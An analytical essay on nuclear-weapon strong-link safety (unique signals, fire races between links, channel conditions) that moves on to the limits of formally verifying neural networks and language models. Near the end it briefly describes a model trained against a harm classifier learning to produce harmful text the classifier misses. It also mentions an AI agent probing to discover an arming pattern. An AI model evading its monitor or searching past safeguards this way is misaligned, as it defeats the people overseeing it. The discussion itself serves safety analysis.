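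All these calculations require that one input moves the discriminator by one step. Cooper examines proposed drive mechanisms that would keep moving for as long as the voltage stays on, so that one long pulse could carry the switch through several events of the same kind. The number of possible sequences is a poor measure of such a switch's safety. A modern pattern consists of 12 unbroken runs, each one to four events long, which gives 4¹², or 2²⁴, sequences. The proper mechanism has the same number, and some people had argued that the two designs were equally safe. But runs of different lengths do not occur equally often in the pattern, and some follow each other more often than others. When Cooper assumes that the accident's inputs follow these regularities, the worst case rises to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, nearly 200 times the figure for the proper mechanism.

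### Two subsystems

Sandia decided that no single device could meet the limit of one in a million per accident, so a weapon has two safety subsystems, each with its own strong link and unique signal. Designers meet the limit by multiplying the two failure probabilities, a step Cooper calls "not defensible" unless the subsystems are independent.

Designers need to know how often the second subsystem fails in accidents that have already defeated the first. Suppose this happens in 1 case out of 100. Two subsystems that each have a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 would then fail together once in 100,000 accidents, which is ten times the limit. If each fails only once in 10,000, the same degree of dependence gives a joint failure rate of one in a million, exactly the limit. Designers therefore have good reason to aim for the stricter end of the goal, which leaves room for some dependence they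 failed to remove.

Some of this dependence would come from the signals. If both strong links used the same pattern, one stray connection could deliver a correct signal to both. The two patterns therefore may not share long stretches, and they should match in 9 to 15 of the 24 places. There is a lower limit because a pattern that differs from the first in every place is just the first with A and B swapped, and a single crossed connection could make that swap.

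Sandia has different people design the two strong links, uses a different operating principle for each, and wants the links to respond differently to the same accident. Both links still come from one laboratory and one production agency, so they could share a design or manufacturing mistake, and there is no formula for the probability of that.

Cooper gives an example of multiplying probabilities without checking for independence. Contractors proposed adding software checks to compensate for a poor signal design. In his composite of three such proposals, the software has to pass 429 separate tests before it sends anything. The designers gave each test a 1 in 2 chance of passing by accident and multiplied these to get 2⁻⁴²⁹, or about 7 × 10⁻¹³⁰. But every test result went through the same bit of memory. If that bit is stuck in the "passed" position, all 429 tests pass. The true failure probability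 is therefore at least the probability of one stuck bit, which is far higher than 10⁻¹³⁰.

### The race between the links

A fire can also destroy the strong link, and safety then depends on the weak link having failed first. Helton, Johnson and Oberkampf, in *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Temperature Dependent Systems*, describe the fire as a race between the two links. If the strong link fails first, engineers call this *loss of assured safety*. The weapon may not detonate, but nobody can guarantee that it won't, because a path for the energy may be open while the parts that need the energy still work.

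Let F_weak(t) be the probability that the weak link has failed by time t, and F_strong(t) the same for the strong link. Then

P(loss of assured safety) = ∫ (1 − F_weak(t)) dF_strong(t).

The term dF_strong(t) is the probability that the strong link fails in a very short interval around t, and 1 − F_weak(t) is the probability that the weak link is still working then. The integral adds up the product of the two over the whole fire. To find F for each link, the analyst needs a curve of the link's temperature over time and a distribution of the temperatures at which such parts fail, since manufactured parts vary.

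In Helton and colleagues' simplest example, the weak link fails somewhere between 200 and 600 °C and the strong link somewhere between 500 and 1,000 °C, with every temperature in each range equally likely. Both links start at 100 °C. The weak link warms by 2 °C per minute and the strong link by 2.1 °C. The probability that the strong link fails first is 0.0372, or about 1 in 27. If both warmed at the same rate, it would be 0.025, or 1 in 40. The risk comes from the overlap between 500 and 600 °C, so a real design should keep the two ranges well apart.

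In an invented example with that kind of separation, the weak link fails at 200 °C on average, with a standard deviation of 10 °C, and the strong link at 300 °C, with a standard deviation of 15 °C. Both failure temperatures are normally distributed and vary independently. The gap between them is then 100 °C on average, with a standard deviation of √(10² + 15²) ≈ 18 °C. If the links are always equally hot, the strong link fails first only when the gap is below zero. Zero is 5.5 standard deviations below the average gap, so the probability of this is about 1.5 in 100 million.

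If flames reach the strong link more directly and keep it 60 °C hotter than the weak link, its margin shrinks from 100 °C to 40 °C, or 2.2 standard deviations. The probability that it fails before the weak link rises to about 1 in 75, nearly a million times higher than before, even though neither part has changed.

A delay in the weak link's failure has the same effect. The formula assumes that a link fails the instant it reaches its failure temperature. Later Sandia work, including Oberkampf's *Effect of delayed link failure on probability of loss of assured safety*, drops this assumption. In the invented example, if both links warm together at 5 °C per minute and the weak link keeps working for 12 minutes after it reaches its failure temperature, both are 60 °C hotter by the time it fails. The probability is again 1 in 75.

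### How far to trust the small number

The figure of 1.5 in 100 million is less trustworthy than the figure of 1 in 75 because it depends on the shape of the normal curve in a region where there are no measurements. For the strong link to fail first at equal temperatures, a weak link that fails at an unusually high temperature has to be paired with a strong link that fails at an unusually low one. This is most likely to happen near 231 °C, which is 3.1 standard deviations above the weak link's average failure temperature and 4.6 below the strong link's. Only about one weak link in a thousand survives to that temperature, and only about two strong links in a million fail by then, so a test of a few dozen parts of each kind would probably include neither. If inspection removed every part more than three standard deviations from the average, all weak links would fail by 230 °C and no strong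 link would fail below 255 °C, so the probability would be zero. The same inspection would only change the other figure from 1 in 75 to roughly 1 in 85, because in that case the strong link can fail first even when both parts are fairly ordinary.

Helton, Pilch and Sallaberry (2013) warn in *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Systems* that a normal distribution has infinite tails, which include physically impossible temperatures. They have seen these tails introduce serious errors into analyses used for important decisions.

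With several links, the answer also depends on how losing the race is defined. If two weak links and two strong links all behave identically, every order of failure is equally likely. The probability that both strong links fail before either weak link is then 1/6, while the probability that at least one strong link fails before both weak links have failed is 5/6. Helton and colleagues use such cases to test their software because the correct answers can be found by counting.

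Two strong links that race against the same weak link also do not fail independently, even if they were manufactured perfectly independently. If the invented example had a second, identical strong link, and both were 60 °C hotter than the weak link, multiplying 1/75 by itself would give about 1 in 5,700. The correct integral gives about 1 in 1,100, five times as much, because an unusually tough weak link puts both strong links at risk at once.

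Analysts also have to separate the variation between parts from their ignorance about the fire. If they think there is a 1% chance that the strong link runs 60 °C hotter, they can include this in the calculation and report an average risk of about 1 in 7,500. But the risk in any particular fire is either negligible or 1 in 75. *Verification of the calculation of probability of loss of assured safety* (Helton, Johnson and Oberkampf, 2007) compared a method that keeps the two kinds of uncertainty separate with one that merges them first, and found a discrepancy between their results. *Evidence Theory Representations for Properties Associated With Weak Link/ Strong Link Systems* (Helton, Brooks and Darby, 2021) adds measures of belief and plausibility, which give lower and upper bounds where the evidence does not support a single probability.

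### The assumptions that carry the result

Keeping the two links at nearly the same temperature matters more than finding an even better pattern. Cooper's pessimistic figure for the signal, 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, is a fortieth of an allowance of 1 in 1,000, while a strong link that runs 60 °C too hot, as in the invented example, exceeds that allowance 13 times over. Cooper recommends placing the weak links beside the strong link. An inspector can then check the weapon's layout instead of relying on a guess about fires.

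In the same way, the designers can make sure that one input moves the switch by one step, that a wrong event locks it, and that the two failure temperatures are far apart. If one of these assumptions is false, the fault is in the hardware, where people can find it before any accident.

Designers cannot fully guarantee two assumptions through the design itself: that no accident will have the kind of memory (dependence on earlier events) needed to reproduce the pattern, and that an accident which defeats one subsystem will rarely defeat the other. They rely on rules, experience and a safety margin for both assumptions, but have no proof of either.

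Premise 1 of the argument is that a strong link's safety rests on analysis covering every relevant input and condition. This is therefore true of the discriminator's logic but only partly true of the rest. The analysis covers every sequence of events and, for the signal, every accident in which each event depends only on the one before it. The one-in-a-million figure for the whole weapon also needs engineering judgment, mainly about whether the two subsystems fail independently.

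## How a strong link lets the rest of the system go unanalyzed

The analysis of a strong link covers a switch, its signal and the parts next to it. Control panels, cables, connectors and often computers sit between the crew and the switch, and any of these might send something to the switch after a crash. Nobody knows what all this equipment would do in an accident. The unique signal makes it unnecessary to find out, which Spray and Cooper consider an extremely important benefit.

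Making every component behave predictably in a fire would be prohibitively expensive even for the first version of a weapon system, and each later modification would add more work. So only two devices have to respond predictably in an accident: the one where the crew enters the signal and the strong link that receives it. Everything in between is the *communication channel*, which only has to work in ordinary use.

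Premise 4 is that no analyzable component can confine a large learned policy. To judge it, the reader needs to know what the designers required of the part they left unanalyzed.

### Signals that would have needed more analysis

The designers rejected several simpler signals because using them would still have required analyzing the channel. One idea from the early 1970s was the "forbidden format", an electrical waveform that no device associated with nuclear weapons had ever used or would ever be allowed to use. Engineers would have had to show that no part of the weapon system could produce this waveform in an accident. They also could not find a waveform that no designer would ever want to use.

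Another idea was a switch that opens when two pulses arrive a precise time apart. But the intervals between pulses in a damaged weapon depend on the details of many components, and one of those intervals might match the one that opens the switch. A third idea was to send pulses down separate wires in a certain order. The designers could have controlled the order of the terminals on the switch, but they would also have had to control the cabling all the way back to the crew.

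With each of these signals, a single coincidence could open the switch. The unique signal avoids this by requiring more than one event, since an accident can easily produce one. Spray and Cooper imagine an accident that connects a microphone circuit to the strong link's wires. The words "Yes!" and "No!" might both register as the same short pulse, because the switch responds only to how long the circuit is on.

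### Three conditions on the channel

The channel can go unanalyzed only if it meets three conditions. First, it must carry only one event at a time. If it held several at once, a single fault could deliver them all together or in a different order, and the probability calculation for the pattern would no longer apply. Spray and Cooper compare the channel to a telephone system. A caller who makes a separate call for each simple piece of a message doesn't need to know how the system works, whereas a caller who sends the whole message at once has to worry that the system will keep a copy, send it to the wrong place or rearrange its parts.

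A plain wire meets this condition because physics makes voltage pulses arrive in the order they were sent. Computers do not meet it automatically. A word, which is a unit of computer memory, may be long enough to hold the whole signal, and engineers will be tempted to store it that way for efficiency. One stray memory operation could then fetch the complete pattern. On a data line shared by many devices, the weapon might also accept a message meant for something else. Spray and Cooper therefore allow only one event per word, per message and per encrypted block. Sending 24 short messages instead of one has little effect on a fast data line.

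The second condition is that the channel stores no information about the correct pattern. A stored copy could become a source of the signal, and even partial information could act as a filter. Suppose an accident generates A's and B's at random, and a damaged component passes on only the event that is correct for the current position. The strong link would never receive a wrong event, which would lock it, and it would open after an average of 48 random events.

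To find such information, Spray and Cooper suggest asking what would have to change if the strong link used a different pattern. Any part of the channel that would need changing contains information about the current pattern. A copper wire would not need changing. A table that "corrects" a garbled first input to the right first event, a garbled second input to the right second event and so on would, even if its designer thought of it only as error correction.

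The third condition is that the channel treats every event alike, without counting events or labeling them with their positions. A component that handles the seventh event differently from the sixth already contains some information about the sequence, and position labels could let a faulty memory sort events into the correct order. Digital equipment often sends a message more than once for reliability, so the receiver has to distinguish a repeat from a new event. Since the messages can't be numbered, Spray and Cooper recommend a single bit that flips with each new event, so that two messages in a row with the same bit are copies of one event.

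Someone still has to check that the channel meets these conditions. But the conditions mostly concern the design of intact equipment, which engineers can read in drawings and code. Engineers don't have to predict what a fire will do to the equipment, because a fire can break connections, make new ones and scramble whatever the channel contains, but it cannot release a pattern that the channel doesn't contain.

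### Where to keep the pattern

If the channel isn't allowed to contain the pattern, the crew has to supply it. Spray and Cooper want the whole pattern stored in a separate object, such as a memory key, a tape cassette or a card with a bar code, which the crew inserts only when they intend to arm the weapon. The device that reads this object sends the pattern one event at a time. It doesn't have to be specially built for accidents, because it has no pattern to send until the crew inserts the object.

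The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Design and Evaluation Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems* (1994) made it a rule that the information needed to generate the signal must be physically unavailable to the signal generator until someone needs it. The Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2023) keeps the rule and adds that the system must erase the information after sending the signal. Spray and Cooper also advise against using the real signal for routine tests and training, because some component might record it unnoticed and still have it when a live weapon is connected. They recommend that crews practice instead with a sequence so regular that nobody would choose it for a real strong link.

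Some strong links receive their signal when sensors detect the conditions of a real launch or flight, so the pattern originates further down the channel than the crew's controls. The sensed conditions and the launch signal then become critical to safety and have to meet stringent requirements of their own, so the designers can leave less of the system unanalyzed.

### Eight keystrokes for 47 events

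In practice, weapon systems have broken the conditions for convenience. For example, the designers of the early strong link with a 47-event signal wanted to use the keyboards that aircraft already had, but nobody can reliably type 47 A's and B's. The signal consists of eight runs, each repeating a single event, so the crew typed the eight run lengths as digits. A module further down the channel expanded the digits into the full signal.

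There are 2⁴⁷ possible sequences of 47 events, or about 141 trillion. Each of the eight digits has at most 16 values, so there are at most 16⁸ possible entries, or about 4.3 billion, which is 32,768 times fewer. Spray and Cooper add that only about 2% of these entries produce exactly 47 events, which leaves fewer than 100 million. Some of the others would not lock the strong link but could leave it partly advanced toward opening.

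Reducing the number of sequences that can be produced can be harmful, because all but one are wrong and a wrong sequence locks the switch. A fault might well produce A and B in alternation, which would lock the strong link if it arrived. The module cannot produce this sequence, because it has 47 runs and the module makes only eight. The keyboard system therefore filters out many of the safe outcomes.

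The formula for the worst-case probability of a pattern gives about 8 in a billion for the full 47-event signal. For the eight keystrokes it gives 1 in 4, because all but one of the digits in the code determine which digit comes next. Adding keys would not lower the worst-case probability, since the added keys might not be pressed in an accident.

The module also fails the test of what would change with a different pattern, because its design reflects how the real signal's events are grouped. The module was often close to the weapon, so most of the channel carried the short code rather than separate events. A keyboard with one key for A and one for B would meet the conditions, but crews would make too many mistakes with it. Spray and Cooper conclude that designers should avoid keyboards altogether.

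### Buffers near the weapon

A second case came from the need to call off an attack. Once a strong link that allows only one try has received its signal, the crew cannot simply take the signal back. Some weapons therefore have a *buffer*, a memory in front of the strong link that stores the 24 events while the weapon is still on the aircraft. The weapon sends them to the strong link only after release. If the aircraft turns back, the crew erases the buffer.

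While the buffer holds the events, the complete pattern is inside the weapon, just ahead of the switch that the pattern opens. Spray and Cooper accept this arrangement, but the buffer then needs the kind of analysis that the unique signal was meant to make unnecessary.

The crew also wants to know whether the buffer holds the arming pattern or a safe one, so some device has to compare its contents with a reference. A permanent copy of the arming pattern would be a possible source of the signal. Designers have often stored a *one-way transform* instead, a scrambled version from which it should be infeasible to recover the original. Spray and Cooper find this less than ideal because it is hard to be sure that no accident could reverse the transform, and because the comparison might allow repeated tries.

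For example, a faulty processor could put one pattern after another into the buffer until the comparison succeeded. At an illustrative rate of a thousand per second, it would try all 16.8 million patterns in less than five hours. The strong link would not lock, because none of these patterns would reach it. So information that confirms a correct guess can be nearly as dangerous as a copy of the pattern. Spray and Cooper would keep the reference for the armed state in the crew's separate key. Without the key, the crew could confirm that the buffer was safe, but any other contents would show up only as "unknown" or "not safe".

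For ground-launched missiles, the U.S. Air Force forbids storing the arming signal "in a directly usable form" within the weapon system. A scrambled copy of the signal might satisfy this rule, but it would fail Spray and Cooper's stricter condition because it would have to change if the signal changed.

### Accidents and adversaries

The entry device also has features such as seal wires, clear indicators and guards against bumping. Spray and Cooper specify that these features are for safety, not security. They are meant to stop a careless or curious "friendly fiddler", not a determined adversary.

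Here, *safety* means that the weapon does not go off by accident, and *security* means that nobody can set it off without permission. A unique signal provides almost no security because its pattern usually isn't secret. Someone who knows the pattern and can reach the right wires can produce all 24 events on the first try. Encryption can keep an eavesdropper from reading the signal, but Spray and Cooper note that it does nothing for safety in an accident.

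A separate device, the *permissive action link* (PAL), handles security. It is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming the weapon without authorization. Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist, lists those PALs are meant to stop: enemy countries, terrorists, rogue or pressured American troops, and allies. Concern about allies was the original reason for PALs.

A PAL's code must be secret, and the people in charge must be able to change it. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) describes locks that need two different codes, so that no single person can open them, and that stop accepting codes after a limited number of wrong tries. A six-digit code has only a million possible values, far fewer than the 16.8 million sequences of a modern unique signal. But if the lock allows, say, five tries, a thief who has to guess has a 5 in a million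 chance of opening it.

An adversary can also try to go around the lock, so the U.S. Air Force requires the authorization device to resist bypass and to reveal any attack on it with an indicator that the attacker cannot reset. The analysis of a fire has no equivalent requirements, because a fire isn't directed at the weakest part of a barrier.

The Air Force requires the system that arms the weapon to be independent of the one that authorizes its use. Its safety evaluations of combat aircraft must assume that the PAL is already unlocked, because an aircraft might crash after its crew has received permission to use the weapon. For ground-launched missiles, evaluators may count some of the PAL's protection, but only if the lock stays closed until immediately before use.

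### What the channel must not do

The strong link can tolerate nearly any failure of the channel. The channel may go silent, garble or repeat its messages, or send a meaningless stream of A's and B's, but it must not contain the pattern and must not search for it. The keyboard module and the buffer weakened the first requirement. The stored comparison weakened the second, because a faulty processor could use it to detect when a search had succeeded.

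Designers can meet both requirements for ordinary wiring and simple computers by leaving out the pattern and any mechanism that could search for it. A damaged cable has no information about the pattern and no tendency to keep correcting its output until the switch opens. A person may have both the information and the motive, which is why nobody relies on a unique signal to stop a thief. A unique signal would also be poor protection against an AI agent that can read documentation, try things and learn from the results, because the agent might work out the pattern even if nobody had given it the answer.

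## What can be proved about a neural network

Nobody can check a language model case by case, as a person can check a strong link's discriminator. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (word fragments), there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. If every atom in the observable universe had tested a trillion prompts per second since the Big Bang, they would have tested only roughly 10¹¹⁰ of them.

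The argument that a capacitor fails before a strong link covers infinitely many fires without listing any of them. The same kind of argument works for neural networks, and researchers routinely prove properties of small networks that have infinitely many possible inputs. An infinite number of inputs therefore does not by itself establish premise 2, that no analysis with comparable coverage exists for a large learned policy.

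### A proof by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which can be any number from 0 to 1. It has two hidden units and one output:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.

*Bound propagation* passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Since both inputs lie between 0 and 1, x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's output has the same range, so their sum, y, is at most 2. This bound holds for infinitely many inputs, but it is too weak to prove the claim. For y to reach 2, x₁ would have to exceed x₂ by 1 while x₂ exceeded x₁ by 1, which is impossible. The bound is loose because the method doesn't account for both units depending on the same inputs.

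*Branch-and-bound* fixes this by splitting the problem into cases. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second unit outputs 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ is smaller, the first unit outputs 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. These two cases cover every input, so together they prove the claim. If the claim were that y never exceeds 0.9, the search would find a counterexample, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

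The best current programs keep track of straight-line formulas instead of plain ranges. When a unit's input z can be anything from −1 to 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1,

because the inputs cancel. This proves the claim with no splitting at all.

Straight-line bounds are sometimes too loose to prove the true maximum. For the network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the true maximum is again 1, but plain ranges give a bound of 2, and straight lines give x₁ + 1/2, which can be as high as 1.5. So the program splits on whether x₁ is smaller than x₂. If it is, the second unit is off and y is at most 1. If it isn't, the straight-line bound is still 1.5, and the program has to split again on the sign of x₁ + x₂ − 1. If this expression is positive, y = 2x₁ − 1, and otherwise y = x₁ − x₂. Both are at most 1,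 so the proof needs three cases.

### Why the cases multiply

A unit is undecided when its input can be either positive or negative within the range under study. Each undecided unit may force a split, and each split can double the number of cases. With 300 undecided units, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Usually there are far fewer cases, because the bounds settle many branches early, as they did above when x₁ was smaller than x₂.

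Nobody knows a general way to avoid the doubling. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues showed that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is *NP-complete*. A method that was fast for every such network would therefore also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, including many in scheduling and logic. People have searched for such methods for decades without finding one.

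Building a logic puzzle into a network shows the connection. The puzzle has variables that are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". The unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when this condition fails and 0 otherwise. With one such unit per condition, the outputs add up to zero only if the 0s and 1s in the input solve the puzzle. The network must also reject inputs like 0.5, which it can do by computing x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable x, since this is zero only at 0 and 1. A method that could always decide quickly whether some input makes all these outputs zero could therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly.

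NP-completeness concerns the worst case, however, and particular problems may be easy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition for verification programs that included 100 random puzzles of this kind, with up to 100 variables. A hundred variables have about 10³⁰ possible settings, yet four of the programs solved all 100 puzzles within the time limit.

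Difficulty also depends on how a network is written down. Another set of problems in the competition was made by splitting some of a network's units, so that the new network computes exactly the same function but has more undecided units. The property still holds but is harder to prove. So a network can be hard to verify even when it computes a simple function, and developers may be able to make networks easier to verify without changing their behavior.

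### What the programs can prove in 2026

The competition has grown. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. The 2026 edition ranked 13 programs on 24 sets, with 467 networks and 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with branch-and-bound, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. In 1,982 cases it proved the property and in 1,182 it found a counterexample. Its results on some of the sets were:

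| Problem set | Parameters in the network | What varies | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | flight situation | 186 | 100% |
| cersyve (control systems) | 1,000 to 4,000 | whole state of the system | 12 | 100% |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | paraphrases of a sentence | 1,080 | 100% |
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | pixels of one image | 18 | 100% |
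| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | pixels of one image | 200 | 88.5% |
| ViT (photographs) | 68,000 to 76,000 | pixels of one image | 200 | 61.5% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The ViT networks are tiny *transformers*, the design behind language models. They were made shallow and narrow because transformers are so hard to verify, and they classify only about 60% of test images correctly. Yet the winner solved a smaller share of the ViT problems than of the VGGNet16 problems, although VGGNet16 is about 2,000 times larger. Some of the VGGNet16 problems let only a single pixel vary, which keeps most units decided.

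A different program, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 ViT properties, far more than any other program did. This result needs checking because the proposers of the ViT set had removed nearly all problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose a program that wrongly reports a proof. The organizers also penalized ACT for ten incorrect results on two other sets.

The overall rate of 94% is also a poor estimate of the share of AI systems that people could verify, because the proposers choose networks and time limits that give the programs a chance of success, and some also remove the easiest problems.

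The properties are also modest. Many of the image problems concern *local robustness*. The program tries to prove that the network gives the same label to a chosen image and to every image whose pixels each differ from it by no more than a small amount, such as one step out of 255. Such a proof addresses the concern in *AI and World Models* that an unsafe case may lie arbitrarily close to a tested one, but it does not cover new photographs outside that range.

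Larger neighborhoods reduce both accuracy and the share of images for which robustness can be proved. Another set uses networks that developers trained to be easy to prove robust. One network, trained for robustness to changes of up to 2 steps out of 255, classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66.0%. At 8 steps, a change that is still hard for a person to notice, the figures for the same design were 57.2% and 35.5%.

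Some properties cover everything that can happen to a system. In the cersyve problems, a program must determine whether a controller's safety certificate, a function meant to separate safe states from unsafe ones, is valid in every state within stated limits. Three programs solved all 12 problems. A strong link has this kind of coverage according to premise 1, but the systems in these problems have only two to six variables.

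The safeNLP problems come closest to language. The proposers took sentences from two collections, one of people asking whether they are talking to a robot and one of medical questions. They generated paraphrases, used a separate language model to turn each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and drew a box around the numbers for each sentence and its paraphrases. The task is to prove that a small network classifies every point in the box correctly. Two programs solved all 1,080 problems, and in 662 of them (61%) the property was false, meaning that the network misclassified at least one point in the box.

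Even a successful proof here gives limited assurance about sentences. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and most points in the box probably correspond to no sentence. The proof also covers only the small network, not the language model that produced the numbers.

The verifiers are ordinary programs and contain mistakes. The organizers recorded 94 answers from one entrant, NeuralSAT, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems with no recorded errors, although its developers had an AI coding tool write it over two months. Ladner and colleagues want to eventually require verifiers to output proofs that others can check. A user would then need to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier that found the proof.

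A smaller problem is that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while real chips round every result, and the order of operations can affect the rounding. An input very close to the boundary of a property may therefore satisfy it on one computer and violate it on another.

### Networks that steer aircraft apart

The ACAS Xu networks have been the standard test since Katz's paper. They are compressed versions of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each of the 45 networks has 300 hidden units, takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, such as a strong left turn. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the networks. One is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

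Checking these properties originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three programs solved all 186 problems with a limit of under two minutes per problem, and α,β-CROWN often needed about two seconds. The property holds in 139 cases and fails in 47.

The ten properties do not completely describe good advice, so a network could satisfy all of them and still output an instruction for the pilot to turn the wrong way. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) starts from a complete description instead. For the ACAS X family of systems, engineers solve a mathematical model of encounters between aircraft to get a huge table of the best instruction in each situation. This table is the specification, but even a heavily reduced version needs about 4 gigabytes of memory, and a current flight computer may have only 512 megabytes.

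A neural network can store most of the table in much less space, but it gets some entries wrong. A *safety net* keeps those entries in a separate small table. The builders run the trained network on every entry of the original table and save each entry where the network's output differs. In flight, the system checks the small table first and uses the network only if the entry isn't there.

The team built this for two simplified, open-source systems:

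- The horizontal system has 40 networks, each covering 53,792 situations. On average they get 99.65% right, and the whole system takes up 4.76 megabytes.
- The vertical system has nine networks, each covering 4,053,465 situations. They get 97.77% right, and the system takes up 222.83 megabytes, of which the small table accounts for 99.4%.

The combined system always agrees with the original table, even if the network is badly trained, because poor training only makes the small table bigger. The method checks every situation one by one, like scanning a lookup table for the word FIRE, and doesn't use bound propagation. This is possible because the sky was divided into a finite number of situations, about 39 million for the two systems together.

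The listing has gaps between its entries, but real aircraft can be at any distance and angle. The system therefore rounds each situation to the nearest entry, whereas the original design interpolates between entries. The guarantee covers what the network does after the rounding. It does not establish whether the rounded situation calls for the same instruction as the real one. An earlier safety net for ACAS Xu, from 2021, compared the network with the table over continuous boxes instead of single points, but only for one pair of speeds.

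The simplified horizontal system also fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion situations for each part of the system. At the 20 microseconds per situation they measured for the small system, a computer could list that many in about seven hours.

A network that agrees with the table is only as reliable as the table. The engineers' model of encounters might be wrong about how pilots react, and the network would then reproduce the mistake. But people can examine the model separately, and the engineers wrote it before anyone trained a network. A safety net can agree perfectly with the table because the right answer to every question already existed and the engineers only needed a way to store the answers.

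### Proving only the last step

Robots increasingly use *foundation models*, large networks trained on broad data, to interpret camera images and spoken instructions. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) judge that existing verifiers are far from able to handle such models, so they divide the robot's policy in two. The large model processes the scene and the instruction and outputs a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. Only a small network, with two layers of 32 units, computes the action, using this list and readings from safety sensors, such as the distance to obstacles in 11 directions.

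The verifier examines only the small network. It must prove that, for a given range of sensor readings, the network never picks a forbidden action, whatever list of numbers the large model sends. If it succeeds, the property holds even when the large model's interpretation of the scene is completely wrong. The unique signal plays a similar role for the wiring between the crew and the strong link.

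The results are less complete than a strong link's 48 cases. The verifier certified 99.4% of the inputs in a simple two-dimensional game, 82.7% for a four-legged robot outdoors, and 78.9% or 91.2% for an indoor robot, depending on which large model was used. For the remaining inputs, a runtime shield has to check actions as they happen. "Certified" also has a weaker meaning here than in the competition, because the method samples points and aims for 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region is unsafe. The robot might still spend much of its time in that unsafe part.

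A real indoor robot had no collisions in 18 trials with the shield, and collided in five of 18 trials (27.8%) without it. It reached the goal in 61.1% of trials either way.

The division works because "don't hit anything" is a condition on distances. Corsi and colleagues point out that the division excludes requirements such as not putting a glass near the edge of a table, because the small network has no sensor for glasses or tables. Only the large model could recognize them, and by design the proof assumes nothing about the large model.

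### How far this is from a frontier language model

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes furthest toward a real language model. It examines whether GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, still chooses the same next token when the numbers representing the input change very slightly. For changes of up to 0.002, the method certified that the choice stays the same in 20 of 50 samples.

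The method does not quite give a proof, because it estimates how much the output can vary and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the samples, but some of the certificates were wrong. When the researchers raised the factor to 2, the errors disappeared on those samples. Testing a factor on 50 samples and adjusting it until the errors stop gives good evidence about those samples, but it does not prove that the method will be right about the next one.

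A model with a trillion parameters would be about 8,000 times larger than GPT-2, and size is not the only difference. The GPT-2 result covers one token after one input, but a language model's answer may be thousands of tokens long, with each token becoming part of the input for the next. The neighborhood is also so small that it probably contains no other sentence, because replacing a single word changes the numbers by much more than 0.002. So even a perfect certificate of this kind would cover one prompt out of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰.

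Premise 2 is therefore false of neural networks in general and true of large language models today. A network with five inputs and 300 hidden units is analyzable in the same sense as a strong link, for properties that matter to a pilot. The limits of verification for such networks have expanded quickly, and faster verifiers, or models trained to be easy to verify, may expand them further. Some researchers also hope to build proofs from an understanding of a model's internal computations. These approaches all address scale, but there is another obstacle that better verifiers would not remove.

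### Nobody can write down "harmful"

A verifier needs a *specification*, which consists of a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. For the first network above, these are "x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1" and "y is at most 1". For a language model, people want a specification like "for every prompt, the answer is not harmful". A verifier cannot use this sentence because it doesn't define which strings of tokens are harmful.

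The same answer can be harmless or harmful depending on facts that are not in the prompt. If two patients leave out the same detail, a dose of medicine may be right for one and fatal for the other. A command that deletes a folder is routine if there is a backup. A condition on inputs and outputs alone cannot distinguish these cases, however carefully it is worded.

An exact substitute, such as a list of forbidden strings, is easy to state, but a model can phrase the same dangerous instructions in many other ways. The list would also block things a useful model should be able to do, such as translating a threatening letter for the police or quoting a dangerous command to warn against it.

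Another substitute is a second network, trained to recognize harmful text. "The second network scores every answer below 0.5" is an exact condition, and a verifier can treat the two networks as one. The competition already has specifications like this. In one set of problems, a network generates an image of a car at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier tries to prove that the two distances match, but even if they do, the car could appear at a different distance in the image. The danger is greater for harmful text, because developers might train the model until its answers score below 0.5, and the model could learn to produce harmful text that the second network doesn't recognize.

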